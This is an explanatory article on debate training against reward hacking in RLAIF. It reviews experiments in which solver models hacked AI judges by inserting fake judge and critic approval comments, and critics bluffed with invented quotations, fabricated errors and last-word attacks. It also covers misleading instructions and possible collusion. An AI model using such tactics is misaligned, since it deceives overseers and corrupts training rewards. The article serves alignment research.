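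The debaters' replies to each other contributed little. On average, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was a stronger model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story. The experiment therefore supports training on debates, but it isn't a test of supervising a more capable model.

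### One model as solver and critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, came closer to that test. It used competition mathematics problems and hid nothing from the judge. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver, "Alice", who wrote a solution, and the critic, "Bob", who looked for a flaw in it. Both could reason privately before writing visible text. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The solver started training slightly below that level but soon passed it.

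The judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If r is the share of votes for the solver, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. With six of the eight votes, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the model then writes a different critique of the same solution and only two votes go to the solver, that critique earns 0.75, so training makes the model more likely to write critiques like it. Similarly, the program can train the solver by comparing several solutions to one problem. Roughly half of each batch trained the model as solver and half as critic.

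Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure what the model had learned, not to calculate these rewards. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training.

### The solver that impersonated its judge

For comparison, the researchers trained the solver without a critic, which is ordinary RLAIF. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver had learned to hack the judge, most strikingly by adding comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. During this training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

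In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary types letter 8 before lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not still be on the pile, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

The solver had assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive after lunch, when some of the older letters are already done. If letters 2 and 5 remain, for example, there are four possible orders, not one. The solver also added remarks in which Bob found no flaw and the judge called the logic sound, then predicted an "Easy win". The judge accepted the solver's answer of 128, but the correct total is 704.

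Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to hack the judge even faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

Hacking also developed faster when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, any solution can include a false claim that the judge is already convinced. A few exploitable problems in a training set could therefore lead to a lot of hacking.

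### What the critic changed

With a critic, the solver learned more slowly, but its accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The table shows peak accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers shows roughly how well the model could have done with perfect rewards. Before rounding, it beat training with the judge alone by 4.67 points. Adding the critic gained 2.11 points, or 45% of that gap (2.11 / 4.67).

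That percentage represents only about two extra correct answers per hundred. It also depends on only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and a single run on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse. With an answer key, a developer could stop ordinary RLAIF when accuracy peaked and lose only those two points. But a developer training a model to give medical advice has no answer key and would see only the reward, which keeps rising as the advice gets worse.

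The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. It is calculated from the numbers of right answers the judge accepted (TP), wrong answers it rejected (TN), wrong answers it accepted (FP), and right answers it rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

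Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. Later in training, 70 answers are still right, but the judge now accepts 69 of them and 25 of the wrong ones. The solver's reward is higher because the judge accepts 94% of answers instead of 75%, but the MCC has dropped to 0.29. In the experiment, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one.

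In one published debate, the critic caught a real error. The problem asked for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The solver worked out that a certain quantity had to be at least 3.62, then got a minimum of about 15.86 by assuming that the quantity could equal 3.62. The critic objected that no three positive numbers reach that value. The judge checked the objection at length and correctly rejected the answer, as the true minimum is about 15.97. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself. The judge repeated the algebra and accepted the solution.

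### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic.

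The reply made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had also found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters. The new result suggests that replies can help in training when the judge relies on the debaters for most of the checking.

The arguments were often poor. The critic regularly bluffed the weakened judge by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Only the solver's first answer matters after training, so this behaviour need not make the finished model worse, but it makes the debates much less useful to human readers.

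### Players instructed to mislead

The researchers also instructed the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In another, the calculation produced no valid number, but the solver answered 1,024 anyway, and the judge noticed.

As training continued, the solver began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, presumably because a correct solution was the easiest way to convince the judge. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver with ordinary instructions, both with and without a critic. The critic still made the judge more reliable and the accuracy steadier.

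A critic instructed to mislead, however, kept inventing errors until the end of training when paired with the weakened judge, and the judge often accepted these as real. The solver still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

This was a mild test, as the researchers say, because an instruction is easier to override than learned dishonesty. The test also shows that rewards can override good instructions. In most runs, the critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, and it became as hostile as a critic told to find the strongest case against the solver.

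### How the critic overwhelmed the judge

Debate moved some of the judge hacking from the solver to the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

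Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess, kept training stable, but at 150 words the critic still became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also recognise that 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. The word limits suited these problems and this judge, and a developer with a different task would have to find new limits by trial and error.

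Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. By that standard, a critic that lies is doing its job as long as the solver learns to write solutions that withstand the attack. They concede that their critic did not meet even this standard, because it relied so much on capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution.

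Another experiment suggests that the critic could assess solutions better than it could communicate its assessments to the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment.

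Debate training also takes a lot of compute. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver took more steps to reach its peak. Using one model for both roles saves memory, but what the model learns as critic may interfere with what it learns as solver.

The experiment covered only mathematics, where a judge can often settle a dispute by calculating. It also scored only the final answer, so a solver could get full marks with faulty reasoning. On questions of taste or values, Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones. The judge and solver were closely related models, and a human supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

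Finally, both players have to try to win. If a model were already misaligned, its two copies could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose debate for training models that are not yet inclined to do this, and wouldn't rely on it to control a model that already is.

### Solvers that improved while the judge got worse

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. Their solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke again after the solver's reply and had the last word.

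As the researchers had hoped, the solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic but less than with correct-answer rewards. But after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject most correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, the critic even called the solution correct at first, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

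The solver could still learn because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions but 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then receive four times as much reward on average, so training pushes the solver toward them. If the critic improved until the judge rejected everything, all attempts would receive the same reward and the solver would learn nothing.

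Wells and colleagues blame the critic's reward, which never favoured honesty, and the fact that the critic spoke last. These can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the basic version and was rewarded for every rejection. DeepMind's word limit and stronger judge probably explain much of the difference in results. Its trials without a word limit went wrong in much the same way as this experiment.

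Kenton and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-30B could solve most of the problems before training. They think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave it room to improve. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to work within the limit. Accuracy also rose in every condition, even without a critic, so the experiment couldn't test whether a critic prevents the collapse seen at DeepMind. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the solver alone.

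### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

A run of 100 training steps cost Wells and colleagues about $250, so testing many versions of a debate soon becomes expensive. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by selecting among many outputs from unchanged models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that a solution was correct.

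The researchers imitated a trained solver by calculating what would happen if the solver drew several solutions from the pool and kept the one the judge rated highest. With ten draws, the top solution of the 50 has a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰ = 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. They imitated a trained critic in the same way, except that the critic kept the critique that most lowered the judge's rating of the solution.

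Without a critic, stronger selection made the solver more persuasive but less accurate on programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. The rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

In one example, a program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique considered a centre with two points attached and claimed that the answer was 4, while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the critic correctly rejected the formula but also miscalculated. The judge, which answered in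 a single word, evidently accepted the critic's calculation.

Gould and colleagues tested only 28 problems in their main analysis, and they say their estimates are too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic. A follow-up comment on their post reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped considerably, which may be an easier alternative to training a better critic. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

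| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Selection among samples |
| Task | Competition mathematics | Competition mathematics | Code, puzzles, formal proofs |
| Limit on critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of critic on solver | Higher peak, no collapse | Higher accuracy with weak judge | Higher accuracy |
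| Effect of improving the critic | Reported as essential | Harsh, false criticism | Almost none |

The last row contains an apparent contradiction. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic, and concluded that the two must train together. Gould and colleagues, however, got nearly all of the benefit from an unchanged critic.

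This may be because a solver that trains for many steps against the same critic can learn what that critic overlooks and exploit it on every problem. Selecting the best of 20 solutions to a single problem gives the solver no chance to learn this. If this explanation is right, selection experiments can rule out bad debate formats with little compute, but they can't show that a format will still work after long training. DeepMind published few details of its trials with unchanged critics, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

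### The human work that remains

In debate training, as in ordinary RLAIF, the AI judge replaces the person who would otherwise assess each output. The critic does not reduce human labour further, but it keeps the judge's verdicts useful for longer. This could make RLAIF practical for tasks where developers now stop training early or go back to human labels.

According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, people would still design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure. At DeepMind, researchers wrote the instructions for the judge and both players, including a rule that a solution fails if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it. They also had to notice that the critic was winning by writing at length, choose the word limits, read transcripts and compare the answers with a key.

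That last check is the hardest to carry over to medical advice or reviews of papers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for this. When a model was trained on rewards from the small Qwen3-4B, those rewards rose quickly, but its scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement. A developer could take such a gap as a warning of judge hacking.

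A separate judge can also be fooled. Another model in the same study did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with AI graders, partly by restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. The grader could then mark down the competing answer for missing them.

Doctors would therefore still have to assess samples of both accepted and rejected medical advice throughout training. Bad advice among the accepted answers would suggest that the solver is hacking the judge, and good advice among the rejected answers would suggest that the critic is hacking it.
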